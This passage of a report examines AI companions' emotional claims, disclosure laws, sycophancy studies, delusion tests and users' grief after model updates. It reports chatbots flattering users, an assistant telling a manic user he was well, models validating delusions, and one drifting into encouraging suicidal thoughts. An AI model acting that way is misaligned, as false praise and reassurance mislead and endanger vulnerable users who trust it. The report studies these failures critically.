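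The assistant may say "I love you" in a romantic story, because a user who sets up a love story has asked for a character who says it. If the user then asks, "Do you really love me?", they may be continuing the scene or asking about the assistant itself. The assistant can ask, "Is that a question for the character, or do you want to know about me?" This briefly interrupts the story, but a user who has begun to believe the character needs the chance to learn the truth.

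### Do reminders help?

A company could regularly show users a notice that they are talking to an AI. This is inexpensive and reaches people who would never think to ask. It might have helped Wongbandue, who had only a small label after the first warning scrolled away.

Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher who argues that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may fail or cause harm. She points to several studies in which people who felt connected to chatbots already knew the chatbots weren't human. She adds that people may confide more in something they believe won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding can strengthen attachment.

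Other research supports the first point. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users gave emotional weight to their conversations despite knowing that the AI was artificial. That knowledge can also be painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who had confided in a chatbot about her boyfriend said that this made her sad because she felt she had nobody else. Reminders every few hours could bring that sadness back, though her remark doesn't show that reminders caused it.

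Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is that a reminder could lead an isolated person to think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot in its world. The evidence is weak. It includes the cases of two teenagers who talked regularly to chatbots before they died and had written a phrase used by an online community about moving to other realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether interest in that community led to risky chatbot use or other stress caused both.

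According to Campos-Castillo, there is no clear evidence that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot prevents attachment. But the case that reminders do harm is also indirect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that her co-author Linnea Laestadius limits her doubts about their effectiveness to people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Someone who thinks they are writing to a person needs to know that it is a chatbot.

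A literal reader may believe both "I am an AI" and "I missed you", because the statements don't contradict each other. New York requires companion apps to state that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", which comes closer to correcting the belief that the AI missed the user. A careful reader may still notice that "human" leaves room for other emotions. If the companion later declares its love, the user has to decide which statement to believe.

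Removing the false claim would address the cause of the problem. Where a notice is still necessary, it could correct a specific mistake: "This assistant doesn't run between your messages, so it can't miss you." Researchers could randomly assign adults to see this notice, a general AI reminder or neither. They would need to measure distress and loneliness as well as what people believe, and have trained staff ready to help anyone in danger.

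### What the law requires

Most current rules concern whether users know they are talking to AI. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is not human if "a reasonable person" would otherwise think it was. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. People harmed by a breach can sue.

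The reasonable-person standard can fail to protect someone like Wongbandue, who may be misled by a chatbot that most people would recognise as one. The required notice also doesn't mention feelings, so a companion could comply with that part of the law and still say "I missed you".

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed another law to protect children, SB 1119. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

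Washington and Oregon set stricter limits on what a companion may say, though their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. That rule covers adults as well as children and addresses what happened to Wongbandue.

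Washington's and Oregon's limits on AI companions' emotional claims protect minors, but not adults who believe those claims. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), companies must take measures to stop companions from falsely claiming to be sentient or simulating emotional dependence in conversations with minors. In Oregon, a chatbot also can't simulate distress when a minor wants to end the conversation.

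China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026 and restrict emotional pressure on users of any age. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) says that providers must not induce emotional dependency or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. These restrictions could plausibly cover a companion that pleads with users to stay, but much will depend on what regulators count as manipulation. The rules also encourage services that support people with special needs.

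The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Under its preamble, providers should also consider the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when a system is intended for them. A developer aiming an assistant at autistic users therefore can't rely only on what most people would notice.

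Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A single "I missed you" is unlikely to meet that test, but an AI companion that used a disabled person's belief that it loved them to extract their savings would be much closer.

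### Rewriting the five stock sentences

These versions stay kind without asking the user to discount anything. The details in them come from what an imaginary user has said.

| Stock sentence | A version that is true when read literally | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm always here for you" | "You're welcome to come back and talk about this again. The service usually works, but not always." | The comfort of someone who will never leave |
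| "I missed you" | "Welcome back. Last time, you had a driving test coming up. Do you want to talk about how it went?" | The feeling that somebody noticed you were gone |
| "I promise" | "I can't message you on Friday. If you write to me after the interview, I can help you go over it." | A commitment from someone else, since the user now has to remember |
| "I understand exactly how you feel" | "You said you're angry with your brother but don't want to lose him. Have I got that right?" | The relief of not having to explain any more |
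| "That's a brilliant idea" | "Starting with a market stall makes sense, because you'd find out whether people buy your jam before you rent a shop." | Some of the excitement |

The new greeting works only if the product has saved a note about the driving test and the user is happy for it to be used. Otherwise, "Hello. What would you like to talk about?" is enough. The new greeting, though truthful, may also encourage attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* notes that remembering personal details can deepen emotional bonds, and recommends giving users a clear way to delete memories. A developer may have to use a less personal greeting for users who want more distance.

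If the product can send reminders, the assistant can set one for Friday and tell the user when it will arrive, instead of saying "I promise". The question about the brother may be hard for someone who struggles to name their feelings, so the assistant could add that they don't have to answer. The praise for the stall is honest only if the assistant would have criticised a worse plan. Training an assistant to sound warm can make it less accurate.

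The assistant also claims to have a feeling in many smaller courtesies. Even the plain goodbye in the experiment with Jessie included "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day". The assistant can say "Have a peaceful day" instead and lose almost nothing. After a mistake, "That was wrong. The train leaves at 9:40" is more useful than an apology that sounds remorseful but leaves out the correct time.

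A developer who can't fix every phrase at once can start with those that would do the most harm to a user who believes them. For example, a user who believes "I need you" may stay up until three in the morning, while one who believes that an assistant was "happy to help" will probably do nothing differently.

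## What does an agreeable assistant do to someone who takes it at its word?

People who discuss a quarrel with an agreeable assistant tend to come away more certain that they were right, and they like the assistant for it. Most users seem to expect some flattery and discount it, so it has distorted their other decisions less than researchers expected. People who take the assistant's words literally may not discount the flattery. But some autistic people are less swayed by social pressure than others are, and no trial has established whether they are easier or harder to flatter.

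### How models learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

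*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers train a model on examples of good answers. By the end of that stage, the models showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

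Correcting only the human ratings may therefore leave most of the problem in place, so developers should also check the example answers. Large commercial models may differ from the ones in this study. Later stages of training also sometimes mattered. For example, the model OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion 82 percent of the time after preference training and 94 percent after a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

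OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, suggests that training on users' approval can make an assistant more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

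Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

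### How agreeable are the models of 2026?

Current models differ widely in how far their replies shift toward what the user seems to believe. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim, they generated 32 prompts in which the user seemed anything from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. Other AI models then judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief made no difference to the replies. A score of 20 means the replies' support for the claim shifted about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief did, measured in log-odds, a scale on which going from 95 to 99 percent is a bigger step than from 50 to 55.

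In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score among the leading models, at 28. Suppose a model with a score of 28 sounds 50 percent sure of a claim when the user seems undecided. If the user seemed 90 percent sure, the model would sound about 65 percent sure.

Every model deferred more when the user gave it a task instead of asking a question, even though Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. At 70, the model in the example would sound 82 percent sure.

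An average across questions can hide how much an assistant defers to users on the questions where they most need an independent opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, the same questions repeatedly to see how consistent their answers were. Across ten of the models, a user's fairly confident opinion shifted the answers about 40 percentage points more on questions where a model's own answers had split evenly than on questions where they had been consistent. Claude Opus 5 did not shift at all. Whether a plan is good often has no settled answer, so a user's enthusiasm for their plan may decide what the assistant tells them.

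A sincere follow-up question can also make an assistant change its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46 percent of the time on average. A user who asks only to check that they have understood, as many autistic people do, might get a different answer instead.

### Quarrels and other decisions

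*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 percent of them that they were not at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments that compared an agreeable model with a less agreeable one. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being in it and read one reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight exchanges. The table gives the difference the agreeable model made on scales from 1 to 7.

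| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.45 | -0.49 |

Participants also rated the agreeable model's replies about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. These effects held whether the replies sounded human-like or machine-like, so a plain style would not protect a literal reader from a reply that wrongly took their side. One possible reason is that the agreeable model less often mentioned the other person or how they might see things.

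The experiments measured what people intended to do about the quarrel, not whether they later apologised. There was also no comparison group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI model, a more sycophantic version or no AI before deciding. The ordinary model gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected AI to push people further apart.

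Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an assistant to favor their existing views and correct for it, while still learning from the facts it gives them. Suppose an assistant rates every plan two points too high out of ten. A user who knows this subtracts two, but one who doesn't will think a plan that deserves a five deserves a seven. The correction also fails when an assistant flatters more than the user is used to. The more sycophantic version brought people less close together than the less sycophantic one, but it left them no further apart than having no AI. People who used AI less than once a week also moved less from their initial leanings, perhaps because they had less experience of its flattery.

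The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Cheng's participants preferred the agreeable model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like an assistant that is somewhat on their side but lose interest when it agrees with everything. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time, which may mean that companies have noticed this.

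### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that it can be hard to keep a warm tone while removing false agreement. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and trained five models on the results. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling or a false belief.

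| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model sympathised and agreed. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but none of the averages is above 12.1 points.

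Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A firm that asks for warmth in its developer message may therefore lose some accuracy too.

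However, the warm style combined sympathy, informality and validating language. The study can't show which of these caused the harm, and an assistant may be able to say "That sounds like a hard day" without saying "You're right". All five models are also old now. Claude Fable 5's score near zero suggests that a newer model can keep its own view in conversation, although the Pander Score doesn't measure how warm a model sounds.

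### Are literal readers easier or harder to flatter?

A literal reader may take "That's a brilliant idea" as an assessment and speculation as fact. If an assistant writes that a theory "could rewrite physics", the reader may conclude that physicists would take it seriously. In Conlon and Schwardmann's account, this reader is at risk because they don't know there is any flattery to correct for. The small study of the chatbot Kuki suggested that autistic users may trust chatbots more and test them less. In Ma and colleagues' sample, some autistic people reported that ChatGPT had agreed with unfounded fears.

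Other experiments suggest that autistic people may care less about approval. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (2011), Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues asked a small group of adults to give real money to charity. Non-autistic participants gave more when someone was watching, but autistic participants did not. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (2012), Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé found that autistic children were less inclined than others to flatter an experimenter about a drawing. In *Reputation Management* (2013), Cage, Pellicano and colleagues concluded that autistic adults can manage how others see them but are less inclined to do so.

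These three studies tested whether people try to please others, not whether they believe praise. Research on framing and conformity is more relevant. In *Explaining Enhanced Logical Consistency during Decision Making in Autism* (2008), De Martino, Harrison and colleagues described the same sum to people as either money kept or money lost. The wording affected autistic adults' choices less than other people's. In *Social Conformity and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2014), Yafai, Verrier and Reidy asked 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children to match lines by length, and sometimes misled them about which answer most people gave. The autistic children were much less likely to go along with the wrong answer.

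A child can see which lines match, but people often ask an assistant about a business plan or a theory of physics because they can't check the answer themselves.

Flattery can influence people by making them like the flatterer or by giving them false information. Someone who cares little about approval may still believe the information. They could find "You're a genius" slightly annoying and still conclude that their theory is sound. Researchers could test this by repeating Cheng and colleagues' second experiment with autistic and non-autistic adults, and separately measuring how literally each person reads.

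### Simulated users with delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Believing "I missed you" because an assistant wrote it is an ordinary mistake, and the user may drop the belief once someone explains how the program works. Tests with delusional users are still relevant to literal readers because they show whether models will challenge a false premise when the user is upset.

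In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 imaginary users based on 40 reported cases. The users' delusions involved emotional dependence on an AI, the belief that an AI was sentient or godlike, or a spiritual mission. An AI model played each user in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or harming others. In matching conversations, the same user was equally distressed but not delusional. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

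With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported users' delusions in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. When users talked about harm, one of these smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, directed them towards help in 37 percent of its replies, but in only 8 percent if they were also delusional.

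When the researchers asked the models to assess users' distress, the models recognised it almost as often in delusional users as in others. With both groups, the models suggested seeking help less often when they comforted the user. When they repeatedly accepted the user's premises, they also suggested it less often, but only with delusional users. This suggests that the assistant should challenge a false premise early, before it has built several replies on it.

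Telling the weaker models to assess distress before replying did not stop them from supporting delusions. Telling them to check for delusions and then plan a reply helped, but the check was unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of messages from people who were only distressed. An assistant that wrongly flags messages in this way might treat a user's accurate account of bullying at work as a delusion.

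An assistant can refuse to support a delusion without being cold. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 and dismissed users' feelings less. The technology news site 404 Media reported another test in which the newest GPT model and Claude were safest and Grok and Gemini did worst. Aquilina's users were simulated, and their conversations lasted only 16 turns, while some real cases involved months of conversation.

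### Jacob Irwin

Jacob Irwin, an autistic man from Wisconsin who worked in IT, had no previous diagnosis of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT endorsed the theory and praised him lavishly. When he told ChatGPT it sounded like a hype man, it replied, "That's not hype. That's history." The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) describes the case, drawing on interviews and a full review of his chats from 1 May 2025.

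According to the newspaper, the log reads like an elaborate role-play, but Irwin said he took the replies literally. He also kept checking them. When he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, ChatGPT told him that crazy people don't stop to ask. Later, when he was eating and sleeping little, he asked whether he was unwell, and it answered, "No. Not by any clinical standard." He said he would have gone to his mother for help if it had confirmed his fears.

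On 26 May, his mother took him to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He soon returned and stayed for 17 days, then went back in late June.

Irwin later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, and that it caused his illness. His lawyers say he spent a total of 63 days in hospital and allege that he once sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours. They also quote a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

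OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). A California court order, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists Irwin's case among the ChatGPT product liability cases. In August 2026, the judge was still approving the team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*), so no trial had yet tested the allegations.

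The chat log can't establish that ChatGPT's replies caused the mania. Mania can make people sleepless, talkative and convinced of their own genius, and Irwin had recently been through a painful breakup. The illness may have begun independently, and ChatGPT may then have made it worse. OpenAI had withdrawn its April update before the May conversations, so that update alone can't explain them.

Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong, and it produced a fluent confession. This is weak evidence of a failure, because her request assumed one, and an agreeable model tends to accept such assumptions. The reply about his health is much stronger evidence. Whatever started the episode, ChatGPT told a man who was barely sleeping that he was well, and he believed it.

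### "Is this a good plan?"

Suppose a user repairs old film cameras and wants to leave a library job to sell them full-time. They have sold 11 in three months, at a profit of about £35 each. They have £6,000 in savings and spend £1,100 a month. They ask the assistant whether leaving the job is a good plan.

A flattering assistant might reply, "This is an amazing plan! You've found your calling, and buyers are going to love you." A literal reader could take this as a sales forecast and quit their job. A blunt assistant might reply, "No. The business will fail." The assistant doesn't know that either, though it may sound more honest, and a reader who believes it might sell their tools.

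A better reply separates the judgement from the facts and the encouragement, and shows how confident the assistant can be about each.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Judgement | "I don't think you should leave the job yet." |
| Facts | "You make about £128 a month from the cameras. At that rate, your savings would last about six months. To cover your spending, you'd need to sell about 32 cameras a month." |
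| Confidence | "The sums are right if your figures are. I can't tell how many cameras you'd sell with more time, because you haven't tried that yet." |
| Encouragement | "Eleven people have paid for cameras you repaired. You could ask to work one day less each week and see whether your sales go up." |

The encouragement is based on something that happened, so the user doesn't have to discount it. The confidence statement is more useful than "I'm fairly sure" because the user learns what is uncertain and can check it. If they ask "Are you sure?", the assistant should repeat which parts are certain and which aren't, and change its judgement only if it finds a mistake or the user gives it new information.

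The user might instead write, "I'm leaving to sell cameras full-time. Write my resignation letter." Botas and colleagues' results suggest that models are much less likely to question a doubtful assumption when the user also gives them a task. The decision belongs to the user, so the assistant should write the letter. But if it knows the user's finances, it can add above the letter: "At your current sales, your savings would last about six months. Do you want to go through the numbers before you send this?"

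## What happens when the character changes or is withdrawn?

Some people grieve when an update changes a chatbot's character or a company shuts the chatbot down. Sudden change may be harder for autistic users than for most, but the evidence comes mainly from small studies of children interacting with robots and from one woman who lost a Replika companion. Researchers have proposed ways to make changes easier, such as advance notice and planned goodbyes, but have hardly tested them.

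### Why sudden change may be harder for autistic people

Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to be distressed by not knowing what will happen, even when a bad outcome is unlikely. On average, autistic people score higher on questionnaires about it than non-autistic people, and higher scorers tend to be more anxious. An update to an assistant could upset someone with this tendency before they have seen what it changed. But these questionnaires don't cover chatbots, and intolerance of uncertainty may be both a cause and a result of anxiety.

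Some autistic people show fewer repetitive behaviours with a predictable robot than with a person, and Dubois-Sage and colleagues suggest that lower anxiety could explain this. They also describe an experiment with a deliberately unpredictable robot, reported in *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021). The 24 autistic children kept taking part when the robot's behaviour varied more, but over time they increasingly looked away from the activity. The study had no non-autistic children for comparison, so it can't show that unpredictability affects autistic children more than others. It also tested a robot that kept varying rather than a familiar character that changes overnight.

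Small changes may matter too. *Sequencing Matters*, a study of robot therapy, mentions in passing that the way some screens flashed in early trials had a big influence on whether autistic children responded, but it did not test this.

An adult who uses an assistant every day learns its habits. They may know that it gives the answer first, that it uses "probably" cautiously and that it won't tease them. After an update, they may have to learn all of this again without knowing which habits have changed. A literal reader who took "I'm always here for you" as a commitment will experience the model's retirement as a broken promise.

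### Drift, variation and updates

A character can drift during a long conversation, differ from one conversation to the next, or change after an update. All three can look alike to a user, but they have different causes.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift in three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave them a direction inside the model that they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

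The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest from it included painful personal disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience was like.

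A user who describes a painful week and then asks the assistant "Did you miss me?" is sending two of these kinds of message. The character may therefore be least reliable when a literal reader most needs an accurate answer. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message affects the model's position more than its previous position does. If so, much of the usual character may come back when the user returns to a concrete request, such as a checklist for tomorrow.

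Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, the method raises a model at 3 to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. In two of the models, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering their scores for maths, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. That is good evidence about safety, but a model can stay close to the assistant character and still switch from short answers to long ones. The users were also simulated, and current commercial models may drift less.

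Variation between conversations has more ordinary causes. Models choose words partly at random, and saved memories, system prompts and the user's own tone can all differ. Training may also not carry over to every situation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained not to say "I missed you" might avoid the phrase in typed greetings but say it in a voice chat.

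Updates can change traits that nobody meant to change. Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors helps explain how. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait, such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers can find one from a written description of the trait, by taking the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Further training can accidentally push the model along such a direction. Developers can use the vector to monitor for this or to steer the model back.

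Sometimes a company replaces the model instead of retraining it. The new model is a different network that has learned the role separately, so saved memories may carry over while the manner of speaking does not. One ChatGPT user, who had created an "AI family" with GPT-4o, understood this, writing that the GPT-5 versions would have the old memories but "wouldn't be the same beings". Users can feel a loss even when they know how the system works.

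### Andrea and Xander

*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an autistic adult losing a chatbot. Andrea, a middle-aged businesswoman, had a six-month relationship with Xander, her Replika companion. Hollis found her through a Reddit forum for Replika users and exchanged emails and messages with her from May to October 2025.

Andrea called Xander her first real friendship "in decades". They communicated in writing, which she preferred, and she didn't have to mask as she did at work. Xander kept her company through autistic burnout and meltdowns. She could also imagine touch and closeness without the sensory overload that physical contact caused her.

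Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status. A reset brought back only his name. Andrea tried prompts that other users had shared, fed in old conversations and turned to ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, Nomi. None of this restored the bond, and she said she couldn't "connect the same way with another AI again". She refused to delete Xander and was still paying for subscriptions while she tried to get her money back.

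Hollis uses two ideas from research on bereavement to explain Andrea's distress. Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. Andrea tried not to cry in front of her husband, and even her therapist, a grief specialist, only sometimes acknowledged the loss. Ambiguous loss is a loss that someone can't confirm or resolve. Xander's account still existed and produced replies, so Andrea had no clear point at which to accept that he was gone.

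Andrea's case shows that a user can't always move their conversations to another chatbot and carry on, and it can suggest why. It can't show how common such grief is, or whether autism made hers worse, since Hollis had no non-autistic user to compare her with. Someone who joins a Replika forum also probably cares more about the app than most users do. Hollis relied on Andrea's own account and could not independently check details of her life or the relationship. That account also doesn't establish whether Andrea read Xander's words literally, and she may have known exactly what he was and grieved anyway.

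### Grief after updates

Larger studies suggest that Andrea's reaction is not unique. Boles reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder.

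| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health figures are based on counts of words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people also use loosely, so they don't measure illness. An update can also change who posts. If contented users stay silent while angry ones write every day, the share of negative posts will rise faster than the share of unhappy users. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, but suspects that the design of these apps makes ordinary users vulnerable too.

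After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, then set 13 February 2026 as its final day, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that users described its loss much as people describe the death of a friend. The study doesn't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same, because the people who join such a campaign are those who minded most.

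Users' beliefs about what happened to their companion seem to affect how they cope. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company's software, and some described it as trapped behind new safety rules. Users who believed the change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion, while those who saw it as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

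A user who takes a companion's words literally may believe that it loves them and that the company is holding it captive, which gives them a strong reason to keep trying to free it. But the posts can't show that this belief causes the repeated attempts, because people who aren't ready to stop may prefer to believe that a repair is possible.

### When the company fails

A character can disappear because its company runs out of money. Moxie was a robot companion that some families bought for autistic children. In 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it would close. The robots relied on servers that the company could no longer afford. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes Sara Harrison's reporting in *MIT Technology Review* on the videos that followed. "I don't want her to leave," one child cried. A parent wrote that their autistic child was "devastated",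 and another parent hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye.

These clips can't show how most children reacted, because parents post videos of children who cry, not of those who move on to another toy. In the Qrobot trial, one guardian said their child adapted in about a week. But families in that trial had agreed to put the robot away, while Moxie's families had no choice.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Users' data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. An adult may therefore find the same character in the app next month, while a different company holds everything they told it. The new owner could also change the character later, so a promise such as "I'll never change" is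 unsafe even when the current developer means to keep it.

### Should a character stay the same?

A constant character is easier to rely on because users don't have to keep working out what it means, and those who plan their day around it can do so with less checking. Autistic children engage more with familiar robot activities, which offers modest support for this. Familiarity also needn't become boring. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* cites a Dutch study in which children's engagement with a robot did not decline over 20 sessions.

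Keeping a character constant also keeps its faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and many people later campaigned to save the model. A developer that had promised never to change an assistant's manner could not make the assistant less sycophantic without breaking that promise. Some users would experience the correction as a loss because the false praise was part of what they liked.

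A consistent character may also deepen the bond. A companion that is patient every evening for three years gives the user more to lose than one they tried for a week. A developer might respond by making the character a little unpredictable, but an erratic assistant could be harder to rely on and seem more like a person. *I See What You Did There* (2021) notes that some unpredictability in a robot may be desirable because it can increase engagement and make people attribute more of a mind to the robot.

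Developers can avoid part of this conflict by choosing which features to keep constant, and the meanings of the assistant's words should come first. If "I'll remember that" means the assistant has saved a note, it should mean that in every conversation, spoken or written. "Probably" should mean roughly the same level of confidence from one month to the next.

The assistant's boundaries should be steady too. Users need to know whether it will role-play a romance or discuss medication, and if it refuses something it agreed to the day before, that can feel like a personal rejection. When a developer has to change a boundary for safety, it should tell users that the rule has changed and that they did nothing wrong. Keeping a user's chosen format, such as short paragraphs with the answer first, does little harm because it doesn't preserve any false beliefs.

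Examples, jokes and exact phrasing can vary, unless the user has asked for set wording. The assistant's judgements must be able to change when the facts do. An assistant that recommended a medicine last year shouldn't recommend it again after regulators have withdrawn it. It can keep the same manner and explain why its answer has changed.

### Ways to soften a change

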